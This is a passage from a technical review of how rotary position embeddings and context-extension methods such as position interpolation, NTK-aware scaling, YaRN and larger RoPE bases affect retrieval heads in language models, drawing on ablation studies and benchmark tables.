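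The citation task also separates finding a passage from copying an answer. The model must output the numbers of the documents that support a statement, so the text it finds differs from the text it writes. Zhao and colleagues scored heads separately for attending to the supporting text and for copying the document numbers. The two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.08 in Llama-3 and 0.07 in Mistral, where 1 would mean the same pattern across heads and 0 no overlap. The heads that attended to the supporting text were mostly in the middle layers. Long-context training therefore affects at least two groups of heads, and the usual copying score would miss the group that attends to the supporting text.

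Training on synthetic data can change the relevant heads without making them work well on real text. Zhao and colleagues took the outputs of selected heads from the model trained on real data and inserted them into models trained on synthetic data. On questions with one relevant document, the Llama-3 model trained on symbolic data scored 0.48. Replacing the outputs of heads found with both real and symbolic data raised the score to 0.73, which closed about three-quarters of the gap to the real-data model. Replacing the outputs of the same number of heads found only with real data gave 0.43, and replacing those of random heads gave 0.50.

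On MuSiQue, however, inserting the shared heads' outputs sometimes lowered the score. The shared heads also lost their general advantage over heads found only with real data when Zhao and colleagues trained all parts of Llama-3 instead of only its attention heads.

The overlap supports the claim that extension reuses existing heads, since training on very different documents would be unlikely to create new retrieval heads in the same places. Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretraining had "randomly primed" particular heads for retrieval. However, their lists all come from fine-tuned models, so they don't show which heads could retrieve before fine-tuning. Tokui and colleagues counted retrieval heads in small models before and after extension, and found that it kept almost all the existing ones and added at most a few.

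## What context extension does to matching across long distances

Context extension keeps most of a model's retrieval heads, so the same heads must match text over much longer distances. This is harder because rotary angles grow with distance. At 32,768 tokens with a rotary base of 10,000, even the slowest of a head's 64 dimension pairs has turned by 3.8 radians, so a perfect match in that pair has a cosine of about −0.8 and lowers the attention score. With a base of 500,000, the same pair has turned by only 0.08 radians, and the cosine is about 0.997.

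At 131,072 tokens the gap is wider. With a base of 10,000, every pair has completed at least two full turns. With a base of 500,000, 15 of the 64 pairs have not completed one. Eight of those have turned less than a quarter of a circle, so the cosine of a perfect match is still positive for them.

All the common extension methods slow the rotation, but they differ in which pairs they slow and by how much. The examples below use heads of width 128 in a model like Llama-2-7B, with a base of 10,000 and a trained length of 4,096 tokens. Extending the context to 32,768 tokens gives an extension factor of s = 8.

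### Position interpolation

Position interpolation divides every position by s before computing the rotation. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, introduced it for the first LLaMA models. The new score at a distance D equals the old score at a distance D/s:

new score(D) = old score(D/s)

Two tokens 32,768 positions apart therefore get the same angles that tokens 4,096 positions apart had before. The slowest pair of dimensions turns by 0.47 radians, which has a cosine of 0.89, and every pair stays within the range of angles it had in training.

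Chen and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B on longer inputs without changing the positions. After more than 10,000 steps, its usable context had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. With interpolation, 1,000 steps were enough to reach 32,768. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The extended model's perplexity on books fell from 7.23 with 2,048 tokens of context to 6.77 with 32,768. The original model's perplexity rose above 1,000 once inputs reached 4,096 tokens.

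They explain this collapse with a worst case. A rotary score is a sum of waves, and such a sum can fit almost any curve. Some sums stay between −1 and 1 over the trained distances but exceed 8,000 beyond them. Because the waves are smooth, the bound on the score is about 600 times smaller between trained distances than beyond them. This proves that scores can become huge beyond the trained distances, but not that they do in trained heads.

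Interpolation helps with long-range matching but disrupts the first step of induction. After interpolation with s = 8, a previous-token head's score peaks at a distance of eight tokens instead of one, so the head would mark each position with the wrong token until further training corrected the angles. The peak is also flatter. In the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions, the cosine one token away from the peak is 0.992 instead of 0.54. To restore the original contrast, the product of the lengths of the query and key vectors would have to grow about 59-fold.

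This suggests a test of whether retrieval heads depend on induction. After interpolation but before further training, heads that rely on the output of a previous-token head should fail even on short inputs, while heads that match tokens directly should be less affected. Chen and colleagues did not measure individual heads.

There is indirect evidence of damage at short range. In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) extended LLaMA-7B from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens with several methods and then ran ordinary short tests. With interpolation, the model's MMLU score fell from 35.7 to 25.9, close to guessing, and its score for choosing sensible sentence endings fell from 77.8 to 70.2. With their own method, the scores were 30.0 and 77.2. Peng and colleagues attribute the damage to the slowing of the fast pairs and put interpolation's practical limit at about s = 8. However, Chen and colleagues'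 longest models have s = 16, and their perplexity was still improving at full length.

### NTK-aware scaling

NTK-aware scaling leaves the fastest pair alone and slows only the slowest pair by the full factor s. Its inventor, who posts online as bloc97, took the idea from neural tangent kernel theory, which suggests that networks need fast-varying inputs to learn fine detail. The method changes nothing but the base:

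b′ = b · s^(d/(d − 2))

The exponent comes from the condition on the slowest pair, which turns by b^(−(d − 2)/d) radians per token. Slowing it by a factor of s requires

b′^((d − 2)/d) = s · b^((d − 2)/d)

and solving for b′ gives the formula. For d = 128 and s = 8, the new base is about 82,700. Pair i slows by a factor of s^(i/63), so pair 32 slows by 2.9.

Some of the pairs in between still leave their trained range. Pair 46, for example, makes 0.87 of a turn in 4,096 tokens. NTK-aware scaling slows it by a factor of only 4.6, so it makes about 1.5 turns in 32,768 tokens. Peng and colleagues report that the method works better than interpolation without further training but worse after fine-tuning, and they attribute the worse result to these pairs. In practice, developers have to set s higher than the extension they want.

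### YaRN

YaRN treats each pair according to r, the number of turns it completes within the trained length. For Llama models, Peng and colleagues recommend these rules:

- If r is above 32, the pair keeps its speed.
- If r is below 1, the pair slows by the full factor s.
- Otherwise, the new speed is a weighted average of the two, with weight (r − 1)/31 on the old speed.

In the Llama 2 example, pairs 0 to 20 stay unchanged, pairs 46 to 63 slow by a factor of 8, and the 25 pairs between them get a blend of the two. This preserves the fast pairs that the previous-token step relies on, and pairs that didn't complete a full turn in training stay within their trained range.

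YaRN also multiplies every attention score by (0.1 ln s + 1)² before the softmax, which for s = 8 is a factor of 1.46. This counteracts the dilution of attention in longer inputs. Suppose a head gives half of its attention to one matching token among 4,096, and all the other tokens score zero. Among 32,768 tokens, the same score would give the match only 11% of the attention. Multiplying the score by 1.46 raises that to 85%. Peng and colleagues chose the factor by minimising perplexity on LLaMA models, so it may not be the best value for retrieval.

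### Further training with a much larger base

In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues at Meta (2023) used a simpler method, raising the base and continuing to train Llama 2 on long sequences. When they asked a model with the old base to return the first sentence of its input, it could not use text more than 4,000 to 6,000 tokens back, even after extensive training on long inputs.

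*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a base of 500,000 and cites evidence from Xiong and colleagues that this value works for up to 32,768 tokens. *Code Llama* (2023) used 1,000,000. The next table shows how much each method slows selected pairs in the Llama 2 example.

| Pair | Old wavelength (tokens) | Interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN | Base of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
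| 16 | 63 | 8 | 1.7 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 32 | 628 | 8 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 48 | 6,283 | 8 | 4.9 | 8 | 18.8 |
| 63 | about 54,000 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 47 |

With the first three methods, the slowest pair has the same angle at 32,768 tokens as it had at 4,096 before the extension. With the larger base, its angle at 32,768 tokens is smaller than the old angle at 4,096, so a match in that pair is stronger than it was at 4,096 before the extension.

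### A lower bound on the base

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, derive a minimum base from one requirement. At every distance up to the desired length, a matching token should on average score at least as high as a random token. The derivation has four steps:

1. Assume that the components of queries and keys are independent and identically distributed with standard deviation σ. A matching key equals the query plus noise that averages zero.
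2. In pair i, a matching key at distance m contributes the average of |q(i)|² times cos(m·θ(i)). The sine terms cancel.
3. A random key contributes the squared length of the average vector times the same cosine. The difference between the two contributions is 2σ² cos(m·θ(i)).
4. Summed over all pairs, the advantage of the matching key is 2σ² B(m), where B(m) = Σ cos(m·θ(i)).

B(m) starts at 64 for d = 128 and shrinks as the pairs rotate. The lower bound on the base for a length L is the smallest base for which B(m) never falls below zero between 0 and L. Men and colleagues found no closed formula for this bound, so they computed it numerically.

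Developers have mostly chosen bases above this bound. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports that Huawei ran the needle test on its large model with several bases before long-context training and picked the one that did best. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) describes ProLong, a series of models extended from Llama 3. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) covers models that also read images.

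| Context length | Lower bound on the base | Bases in use |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27,000 | 10,000 (Llama 2) |
| 8,000 | 84,000 | 500,000 (Llama 3) |
| 32,000 | 640,000 | 1 million (Mistral-7B-v0.2), 1.6 million (Pangu Ultra) |
| 64,000 | 2.1 million | 8 million (ProLong) |
| 128,000 | 7.8 million | 25.6 million (Pangu Ultra), 4 million (vision-language models) |
| 512,000 | 64 million | 128 million (ProLong) |

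Doubling the length roughly triples the bound, but it only doubles the base calculated with the NTK-aware formula. This may be why developers often end up using larger bases than the formula gives. For ProLong at 64,000 tokens, the formula gave a base of about 4 million, but 8 million worked better.

Llama 2 and the vision-language models break the bound and still work. A moderate increase in the base was enough for the vision-language models. Men and colleagues themselves call the bound "not very strict", because a stack of layers can pass information on over several steps.

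The derivation also gives all pairs equal weight, but real heads don't have to. By the bound, a base of 10,000 supports between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, while a head that matched only through its slowest pair could reach 13,600. Heads that rely mainly on their slow pairs, as many in Gemma 7B seem to, may reach well past the bound.

*Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) derives a higher minimum base, about 145,000 for 8,000 tokens in a model with 32 layers. It also argues that extending a model without changing its base consistently fails. Position interpolation is a counterexample, since Chen and colleagues kept the base at 10,000 and slowed the rotation by rescaling positions. Matching depends on the angle of rotation, and raising the base is only one way to reduce it.

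### Low perplexity with failed retrieval

Men and colleagues tested their bound by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 32,000-token inputs with bases from 10,000 to a trillion. Perplexity barely differed between bases, but accuracy on the Long-eval test dropped sharply for bases below the bound. In Long-eval, the model is given many similar lines, each with its own number, and must report the number on one of them. A base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very low accuracy. In the conference version, Xu, Men and colleagues (2024) added results on RULER, where average scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 7.4 to 67.7 depending only on the base.

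Perplexity barely reflects the failure because most words can be predicted from nearby text. When Xiong and colleagues tested their model on books with inputs of 32,768 tokens, its perplexity was 6.55 with the old base and 6.32 with the new one, even though the model with the old base could not use the beginning of its input.

Very small bases are the clearest case. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) found that 10,000 was the worst base for fine-tuning, and that both larger and smaller bases extended the context further. It proposed a base of 500, which gave a context of almost a million tokens after training on 16,000-token inputs. With that base, the slowest pair has a wavelength of about 2,850 tokens, so every pair completes a full turn during training and longer inputs produce no new angles. But the match in that pair falls to zero at a distance of about 710 tokens.

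Men and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with a base of 500. Its perplexity stayed low up to 128,000 tokens, but it could not retrieve information even from inputs of 1,000 tokens, which the original model handles easily. They suggest that the model had learned to rely on nearby text, which keeps predictions stable at any length. They also trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch with a base of 100, on a trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096. It could retrieve only from about the last 500 tokens, so training on long sequences did not make up for the small base.

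Another experiment tests the bound separately from the older explanation that models fail on long inputs because those inputs produce angles that didn't occur in training. Men and colleagues extended Llama 2's context from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens in two ways that both avoid such angles. One used a base of 5 million. The other slowed the rotation of pairs 44 to 63 by a factor of 8 and that of the faster pairs by less, much as YaRN does, but without YaRN's change to the softmax.

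| Rotation | Long-eval at 15,000 tokens | Long-eval at 30,000 tokens | Distances with B(m) below zero, up to 15,000 | The same, up to 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base of 5 million | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow pairs slowed by 8 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 97 | 2,554 |

(The paper labels the last two columns as distances where B(m) is zero or more, but its argument only works if B(m) is negative there.) At 30,000 tokens, the second model retrieved nothing, so keeping angles within their trained range is not enough. At 15,000 tokens, it did slightly better than the first model even though B(m) was negative at 97 distances. Retrieval seems to work when B(m) is negative at a few distances and fail when it is negative at many, whereas the bound rules out a base if B(m) is negative at even one. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) warns similarly about a formula from *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based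 Extrapolation*. The usable length also depends on the training data, the behaviour of the attention heads and the task.

### Whether a larger base has a cost

A larger base slows rotation, which may help matching, but it may also cause fewer retrieval heads to form. Bayram tested for this drawback by comparing the number of retrieval heads with the base in four models.

| Model | Base | Retrieval heads |
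|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 |

The number of heads does not fall as the base rises. But the models also differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture, and Bayram does not claim that the base causes the differences in head count. Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 share a base but differ by 40 heads, while the two Llama models differ by only five despite a 50-fold change in the base, so other factors evidently matter more.

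The comparison also doesn't show whether a larger base helps the heads match across longer distances. Bayram used only inputs that fitted every model, so they were presumably no longer than Llama-2's limit of 4,096 tokens. At that distance, even a base of 10,000 hardly weakens a match in the slowest pair. A better test would count retrieval heads at several input lengths in versions of one model that differ only in their base, such as those Men and colleagues made from Llama-2-7B.

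Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, argue that larger bases have a drawback on inputs longer than those in training. They trained small models on 512-token sequences from Wikipedia and measured perplexity at several lengths.

| Base | 512 tokens (trained length) | 1,512 tokens | 2,512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 19.58 | 21.19 | 24.20 |
| 10,000 | 19.39 | 43.63 | 84.45 |
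| 500,000 | 19.35 | 40.39 | 77.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.35 | 37.94 | 74.26 |

Within the trained length, a larger base improves perplexity by about 1%. On longer inputs, the models with large bases do far worse than the one whose base equals the trained length. Oka and colleagues conclude that developers should set the base close to the trained length if the model must handle longer inputs, and higher otherwise.

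However, the penalty does not grow steadily with the base. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000, a larger base slightly improves the results at 1,512 and 2,512 tokens. After extension to 1,512 tokens with YaRN, the results for the large bases follow no consistent order. At 25,512 tokens, perplexity was 86 with a base of 10,000, 51 with 500,000 and over 100 with 1,000,000, compared with 23 with a base of 1,512. The experiment therefore supports a contrast between very small and large bases but gives little reason to prefer 10,000 to 500,000.

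These scores also measure perplexity, which can stay low when a model fails to retrieve. A base of 512 is far below the minimum of 4,300 that Men and colleagues calculate for 1,000 tokens, and close to the base of 500 that made Llama-2-7B unable to retrieve. A model that ignored distant text could produce the results in the first row. The best base may also depend on the task, as *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) found by testing transformers on artificial-language strings longer than those in training.

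Another finding by Oka and colleagues fits the evidence that extension reuses existing heads. In every model they studied, queries and keys tend to be largest in a narrow band of pairs, near the pair that makes about 0.6 of a turn within the trained length. This band forms early in training and hardly moves during extension. Its average position went from pair 54 to pair 52 in Llama 2 after YaRN, and from 43 to 40 in Llama 3 after the similar method that Meta used for Llama 3.1.

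### Why longer inputs disturb attention

Inputs beyond the trained length produce angles the model hasn't seen, because many pairs never complete a turn in training. *CoPE* (2026) calculates that only the first 35 of the 64 pairs do so in Llama-3-8B, which was trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines Llama 3, Gemma and OLMo models to find the step at which these angles break attention.

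Within the trained length, a head's queries form one tight cluster and its keys another, on roughly opposite sides of the origin, so most attention scores are negative. The first token's key vector is unusually short, so its score with any query is close to zero, higher than the rest. This token, called an attention sink, receives most of the attention by default and adds little to the output. A matching token takes attention away from the sink only if its score rises above the sink's.

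On longer inputs, the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions move queries and keys away from their clusters until the queries and keys overlap. Some keys then get high scores by chance and outweigh the sink. In Llama 3, the sink's share of attention was stable up to 8,000 tokens and then fell towards zero. When Wertheimer and colleagues calculated attention without rotation, the share hardly changed with length.

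Retrieval heads and induction heads should especially need a working sink, because both attend to the start of the input when they find no match. Without the sink, a copying head would copy arbitrary tokens when it finds no match, instead of copying nothing. This is an inference, because Wertheimer and colleagues measured averages over heads and did not single out retrieval heads.

Their measurements also conflict with an assumption behind the lower bound. Men and colleagues assume that a matching key is a noisy copy of the query and that random keys come from the same distribution as queries. In the trained models, keys and queries occupy different regions, and even a matching key is roughly perpendicular to its query. The bound may still predict roughly where retrieval fails, but its derivation does not describe how these heads match.

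Wertheimer and colleagues then trained 3-billion-parameter models on 4,096-token inputs, using several kinds of rotation, and tested them on RULER. Their design, RoPE-ID, rotates only half of each head's dimensions, so the other half keeps queries and keys separate at any distance between tokens. The rotating pairs turn fast enough to complete at least two turns in training, and RoPE-ID rescales attention scores on longer inputs.

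| Rotation | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base of 500,000 | 46.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Small base, every pair completes a turn in training | 28.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Base of 500,000, with YaRN added after training | 43.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 |
| RoPE-ID | 44.9 | 43.4 | 42.0 |

The first two rows repeat Oka and colleagues' trade-off on a test that includes retrieval. The small base does better beyond the trained length, but its scores there are still poor, and it loses two-fifths of the score within the trained length. YaRN removes most of the large base's disadvantage without further training, although it had to be given the length of each input in advance. A large base is therefore a disadvantage mainly for models used past their trained length without an extension method.

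## Which rotary frequencies retrieval heads depend on

The common methods of extending a model's context all slow the rotation, because a match between distant tokens is preserved only in pairs of dimensions that have not rotated far. If this reasoning is right, retrieval heads should depend mainly on their slowest pairs. Two studies tested this by deleting dimensions from retrieval heads, and in both the slowest pairs mattered most. It is less clear what information these pairs carry. They could help a head locate a distant token or recognise it at any distance.

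### Fast pairs go unused in long-distance lookup

A head that looks up a fact has to recognise it wherever it happens to be. In a fast pair, the angle between query and key changes so quickly with distance that the same match raises the score at some distances and lowers it at others. If the distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to L, the average cosine of a perfect match in pair i is

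average cosine = sin(L·θ(i)) / (L·θ(i))

With 64 pairs, a base of 10,000 and L = 2,048, this is 0.99 for pair 63, 0.43 for pair 48, 0.05 for pair 32 and nearly zero for pair 0. Storing information in the fast pairs would therefore do little to improve such a head in training. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (Chiang and Yogatama, 2025) proposed this effect and tested it first on a single attention head with 128 dimensions.

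The head had to learn 1,000 key-value pairs and return the right value for each query. Every example contained 128 of these pairs, chosen at random, at positions up to 2,048. With RoPE, the head learned small query and key values in its fastest-rotating dimensions. Deleting those dimensions hardly changed its performance, but deleting the slowest ones greatly reduced it. An identical head without RoPE showed neither pattern.

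Chiang and Yogatama then tested three chat models. Each model answered 2,655 questions, with 20 documents per question, only one of which contained the answer. They chose retrieval heads by the amount of attention from the question and answer to the instructions and documents, a looser criterion than copying. They masked 16 or 32 of the 128 query dimensions in each of these heads. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over cases where the answer was in the first, tenth or last document.

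| Dimensions masked | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| 16 fastest | 55.0 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| 32 fastest | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| 16 slowest | 27.7 | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| 32 slowest | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

Masking the fastest-rotating quarter of the dimensions lowered scores by at most 2.2 points, while masking the slowest-rotating quarter lowered them by 20 to 58 points.

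The damage also depended on distance in two of the models. With the 16 slowest dimensions masked, Llama answered 52% of the questions correctly when the answer was in the last document, right before the question, but 14% when it was in the first. OLMo scored 56% and 42%. This makes sense because over a short distance the moderately fast pairs have not rotated far either, so they can still be used for matching. Qwen scored about 20% wherever the answer was, which the paper does not discuss.

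It is not entirely clear which dimensions Chiang and Yogatama masked. These models store the two halves of each pair 64 places apart, and Bayram implies that Chiang and Yogatama counted dimensions in storage order. If so, the "last 16" dimensions are one half of each of the 16 slowest pairs, rather than both halves of the slowest eight. Either way, the study compares slow pairs with fast ones. A more serious problem is that it did not mask random dimensions, or the slow dimensions of other heads, as controls, so the damage might not be specific to retrieval heads.

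### The experiment with controls

Bayram added both controls, using the passphrase test on OLMo-2-7B. The needle was in the middle of a 4,096-token input, about 2,000 tokens before the question. When Bayram zeroed 16 dimensions in a single head, the model still solved every test, since one head has little influence. Bayram therefore zeroed the same kind of dimension in the 30 highest-scoring retrieval heads at once and ran 200 tests.

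| Dimensions set to zero | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 16 fastest | 1.00 |
| 16 random | 1.00 |
| 16 with the largest query weights | 1.00 |
| 16 with the smallest query weights | 0.985 |
| 16 slowest | 0.885 |
| 16 slowest, in other heads of the same layers | 1.00 |

The loss is 23 failures in 200 tests, and two repetitions with different random seeds scored 0.86 and 0.91. The loss grows steeply with larger cuts.

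| Dimensions set to zero | Slowest | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0.375 |

When 32 dimensions are zeroed in the retrieval heads, the model nearly always fails if they are the slowest dimensions and nearly always succeeds if they are random ones. This is the strongest result in the paper, but it lacks one of the controls. Bayram tested other heads with only 16 dimensions zeroed, where the effect was small even in retrieval heads, so it is unknown whether zeroing the 32 slowest dimensions in other heads would also harm the model.

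Cutting 16 dimensions had little effect on ordinary prediction, raising perplexity on plain text from 2.17 to 2.19. But a perplexity near 2 is very low for prose, so the passages may have been repetitive or in the training data, which would make this a weak check.

The same cut reduced recall far more in Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.00 to 0.31 averaged over three runs. The controls were less clean than in OLMo-2. Zeroing the same dimensions in other heads reduced recall to 0.92, and perplexity rose by about 10%, so these dimensions also serve purposes other than retrieval in Qwen.

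The result also depends on how many retrieval heads have their slow dimensions zeroed. In the next table, the loss is the difference in recall between zeroing the slowest eighth of the dimensions and zeroing the fastest eighth.

| Model | Heads changed | Share of detected retrieval heads | Loss of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30 | 30% | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51 | 50% | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 101 | 100% | 0.975 |
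| Mistral-7B | 30 | 31% | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B | 60 | 62% | 0.225 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 100% | 0.69 |

Changing only 30 heads in Mistral does not reveal that the model needs its slow pairs, evidently because the untouched heads still do enough of the retrieval. This fits the earlier finding that retrieval heads can partly stand in for one another.

When about half of the detected heads were changed, all five models that Bayram tested, including Gemma-2-9B, lost recall. The losses ranged from 0.125 in OLMo-2 to 0.72 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Mistral, however, the same change in other heads reduced recall to zero, so the damage was not specific to the detected heads. When Bayram selected Mistral's heads by a stricter copying score, changing them removed all recall, while the same change in other heads had no effect. But the paper reports the original Mistral test twice, with a control recall of 0.00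 in one report and 0.585 in the other. Results this unstable make the effect sizes unreliable, and Bayram claims only that the direction of the effect is the same in every model.

That claim rests on one author's work. Only OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5-7B had repeated runs. Nearly all the inputs had 4,096 tokens, far fewer than these models can process. In the one longer test, with 8,192 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B, recall was 0.22, compared with 0.28 in the matching run at 4,096. Bayram takes this drop as a sign that the dependence grows with distance, but recall varied just as much across the three runs at 4,096 tokens, from 0.28 to 0.34.

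### Position or content

Bayram concludes that the slow dimensions "encode long-range position", arguing that a head can relate two distant tokens only through dimension pairs that have not yet completed a full rotation. That condition is correct, but it supports a different conclusion, because a pair that has barely rotated carries little information about distance.

In OLMo-2, the 16 slowest dimensions are pairs 56 to 63. At a base of 500,000, pair 56 turns by only 0.042 radians over 4,096 tokens, and the others turn less. A perfect match between query and key in these pairs loses less than 0.1% of its strength across the entire input. Even at the angle where the cosine changes fastest, distance could shift the score by only about 4% of the product of the lengths of the query and key vectors. If the vectors were very long, that shift could be large enough to roughly distinguish near tokens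 from far ones, but the faster pairs would do this much better.

The larger cut leads to the same conclusion. Zeroing 32 dimensions removes pairs 48 to 63, which turn by at most 0.22 radians, and this was enough to lower recall to 0.175. A formula by Oka and colleagues puts the wavelength of the pair best suited to telling positions apart at 1.4 times the training length. For 4,096 tokens, that is around pair 33, well outside the range removed.

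So the slow pairs work more like channels for content at any distance, as Barbero and colleagues argued from the large queries and keys they found in those pairs in Gemma 7B. The method in *Full Attention Strikes Back* relies on the same idea and selects tokens for retrieval heads using only the slow part of the heads' queries and keys.

Zeroing a dimension removes both its content and its rotation, so it can't separate their effects. A better test leaves the numbers in place and stops only the rotation. In *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, Shi, Yin and Li (2026) tried both zeroing and stopping rotation on every pair in every head of several models, and compared the effects on attention. They used the last 128 tokens of book excerpts, mostly 32,768 tokens long. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that attend most from a question to its evidence changed their attention considerably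 when a slow pair was zeroed, but much less when it only stopped rotating. Some heads in Llama-3.1-8B behaved the same way. These inputs were eight times as long as most of Bayram's, so the rotation of slow pairs had more opportunity to affect attention. However, the test measured attention, not answers, and many heads with this pattern also depended on faster pairs for position.

Shi and colleagues measured how rotation affects answers in their own small model, which has 380 million parameters, 32 rotary pairs per head and a training length of 2,048 tokens. After training, they stopped the rotation of two neighbouring pairs at a time in all heads. They averaged the model's scores over six tasks in which it completes a statement with a fact from the text.

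| Pairs no longer rotating | Turns over 2,048 tokens | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.7 |
| 17 and 18 | 2.4 and 1.8 | 23.4 |
| 19 and 20 | 1.4 and 1.0 | 27.4 |
| 21 and 22 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 21.6 |
| 23 and 24 | 0.4 and 0.3 | 24.9 |
| 25 and 26 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 26.4 |
| 29 and 30 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 27.6 |

Stopping the rotation of pairs 29 and 30 made no real difference, so the model does not get positional information from them. Stopping pairs 21 and 22 lowered the score from 17.6 to 2.2 on one of the six tasks, which has mostly long prompts. The slow pairs may carry nearly no positional information, but retrieval as a whole does depend on position, at least in a small model that has learned to use positions across its training length.

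In Gemma 7B, the model behind the original argument, Shi and colleagues found that stopping the rotation had strong effects up to about pair 120 of 128. Much of the region that Barbero and colleagues had suspected of carrying meaning therefore depends heavily on position. Large queries and keys show that a head uses a pair, but not what it uses the pair for. In the two middle layers that Shi and colleagues examined more closely, heads that attend from questions to evidence still tended to use slow pairs in a way that depended little on rotation. The view that slow pairs carry content therefore still fits retrieval heads, but it is too broad as a description of slow pairs in general.

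HeadMem compares queries and keys without rotation, and it has been tested on much longer inputs. Ma and colleagues found that at 128,000 tokens, its heads in Llama-3.1-8B still selected the answer more often than BM25 did (for 80.9% of the development questions, against 69.3%). Rotation is therefore unnecessary for finding the answer. The result doesn't show which pairs do the matching, because without rotation every pair preserves a match. The heads were also chosen for working well under these conditions, which favours heads that never depended on rotation.

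Retrieval heads may also use slow pairs to keep their attention on the first token until they find a match, which could account for part of the damage in the zeroing experiments. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues describe a head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the first token of the input. They believe that the fast pairs detect the apostrophe and a band of slow pairs supplies the default. If retrieval heads work similarly, zeroing the slow pairs would scatter their attention over the document, and recall would fall even if the match itself depends on other pairs. Testing this would require measuring where the heads attend after the zeroing.

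### Is rotation a help or an obstacle?

If long-range matching works best in dimension pairs that barely rotate, one remedy is to raise the RoPE base until there are enough of these pairs. This leaves the fast pairs available to previous-token heads. On this view, RoPE works well for retrieval once the base is large enough. Bayram favours this view, pointing out that a larger base changes the dimensions that retrieval heads depend on.

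On the other view, rotation wastes capacity in any head that has to match at all distances, and some heads or layers would be better off without it. Shi and colleagues give a short proof of the underlying conflict. Suppose a head with h dimensions is to apply the same matching rule C at two different distances u and v, and that C uses all h dimensions. Writing W(Q) and W(K) for the query and key matrices and R(u) for the rotation at distance u, the head needs

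W(Q)ᵀ R(u) W(K) = C = W(Q)ᵀ R(v) W(K)

Because C has full rank, both matrices must be invertible. Cancelling them leaves R(u) = R(v), which is false for two different rotations. This contradiction doesn't arise in a head without rotation. The proof assumes exact equality, but real heads can work with a much looser match. In OLMo-2's slowest-rotating pairs, the two sides differ so little over 4,096 tokens that the conflict hardly matters. A head that relies on these pairs loses the use of its others.

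The two remedies differ in degree, since a pair with an extremely long wavelength hardly rotates. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models in which a share of the slowest pairs did not rotate at all. The next table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Rotation | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All pairs, base 10,000 | 4.463 |
| All pairs, base 500,000 | 4.449 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 |
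| Only the fastest quarter | 4.530 |
| None | 4.859 |

Stopping the slowest quarter of the rotary frequencies did not worsen perplexity and may have improved it slightly. But the differences between the first three rows are tiny, and perplexity is a poor measure of retrieval.

Shi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with needle tests, again with 380 million parameters and a training length of 2,048 tokens. A model in which all 32 pairs rotated found 47% of the needles at 2,048 tokens and 11% at 4,096. A model trained with only pairs 0 to 20 rotating found 100% and 83%, but its results were erratic beyond the training length. In more detailed tests, it found 99% of the needles at 2,560 tokens, 24% at 3,072 and 83% at 4,096. It may have failed at some lengths because combinations of the pairs that still rotate can encode distance across the whole input.

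Other designs remove rotation from entire layers or heads. Shi and colleagues describe one from *RoPE to NoPE and Back Again* (Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which layers with rotation read only nearby text and layers without it read everything. Bayram cites work by Gelberg and colleagues (2025) that drops a model's position embeddings after pretraining to extend its context.

In Shi and colleagues' design, some heads in each layer read the whole input without rotation, while others handle order and nearby text through linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a summary of fixed size. For comparison, the researchers trained one version in which the whole-input heads used rotation and another in which the nearby-text heads used ordinary rotary attention over the last 128 tokens. The needle scores are averages over inputs of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens.

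| Model (380 million parameters) | Short reasoning tests | Retrieval within 2,048 tokens | Needle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 42.3 | 25.0 | 13.8 |
| Divided heads, far-reaching heads rotate | 42.6 | 23.7 | 22.4 |
| Divided heads, far-reaching heads don't rotate | 42.8 | 29.0 | 68.4 |
| The same, with a 128-token window for the other heads | 42.1 | 29.3 | 89.9 |

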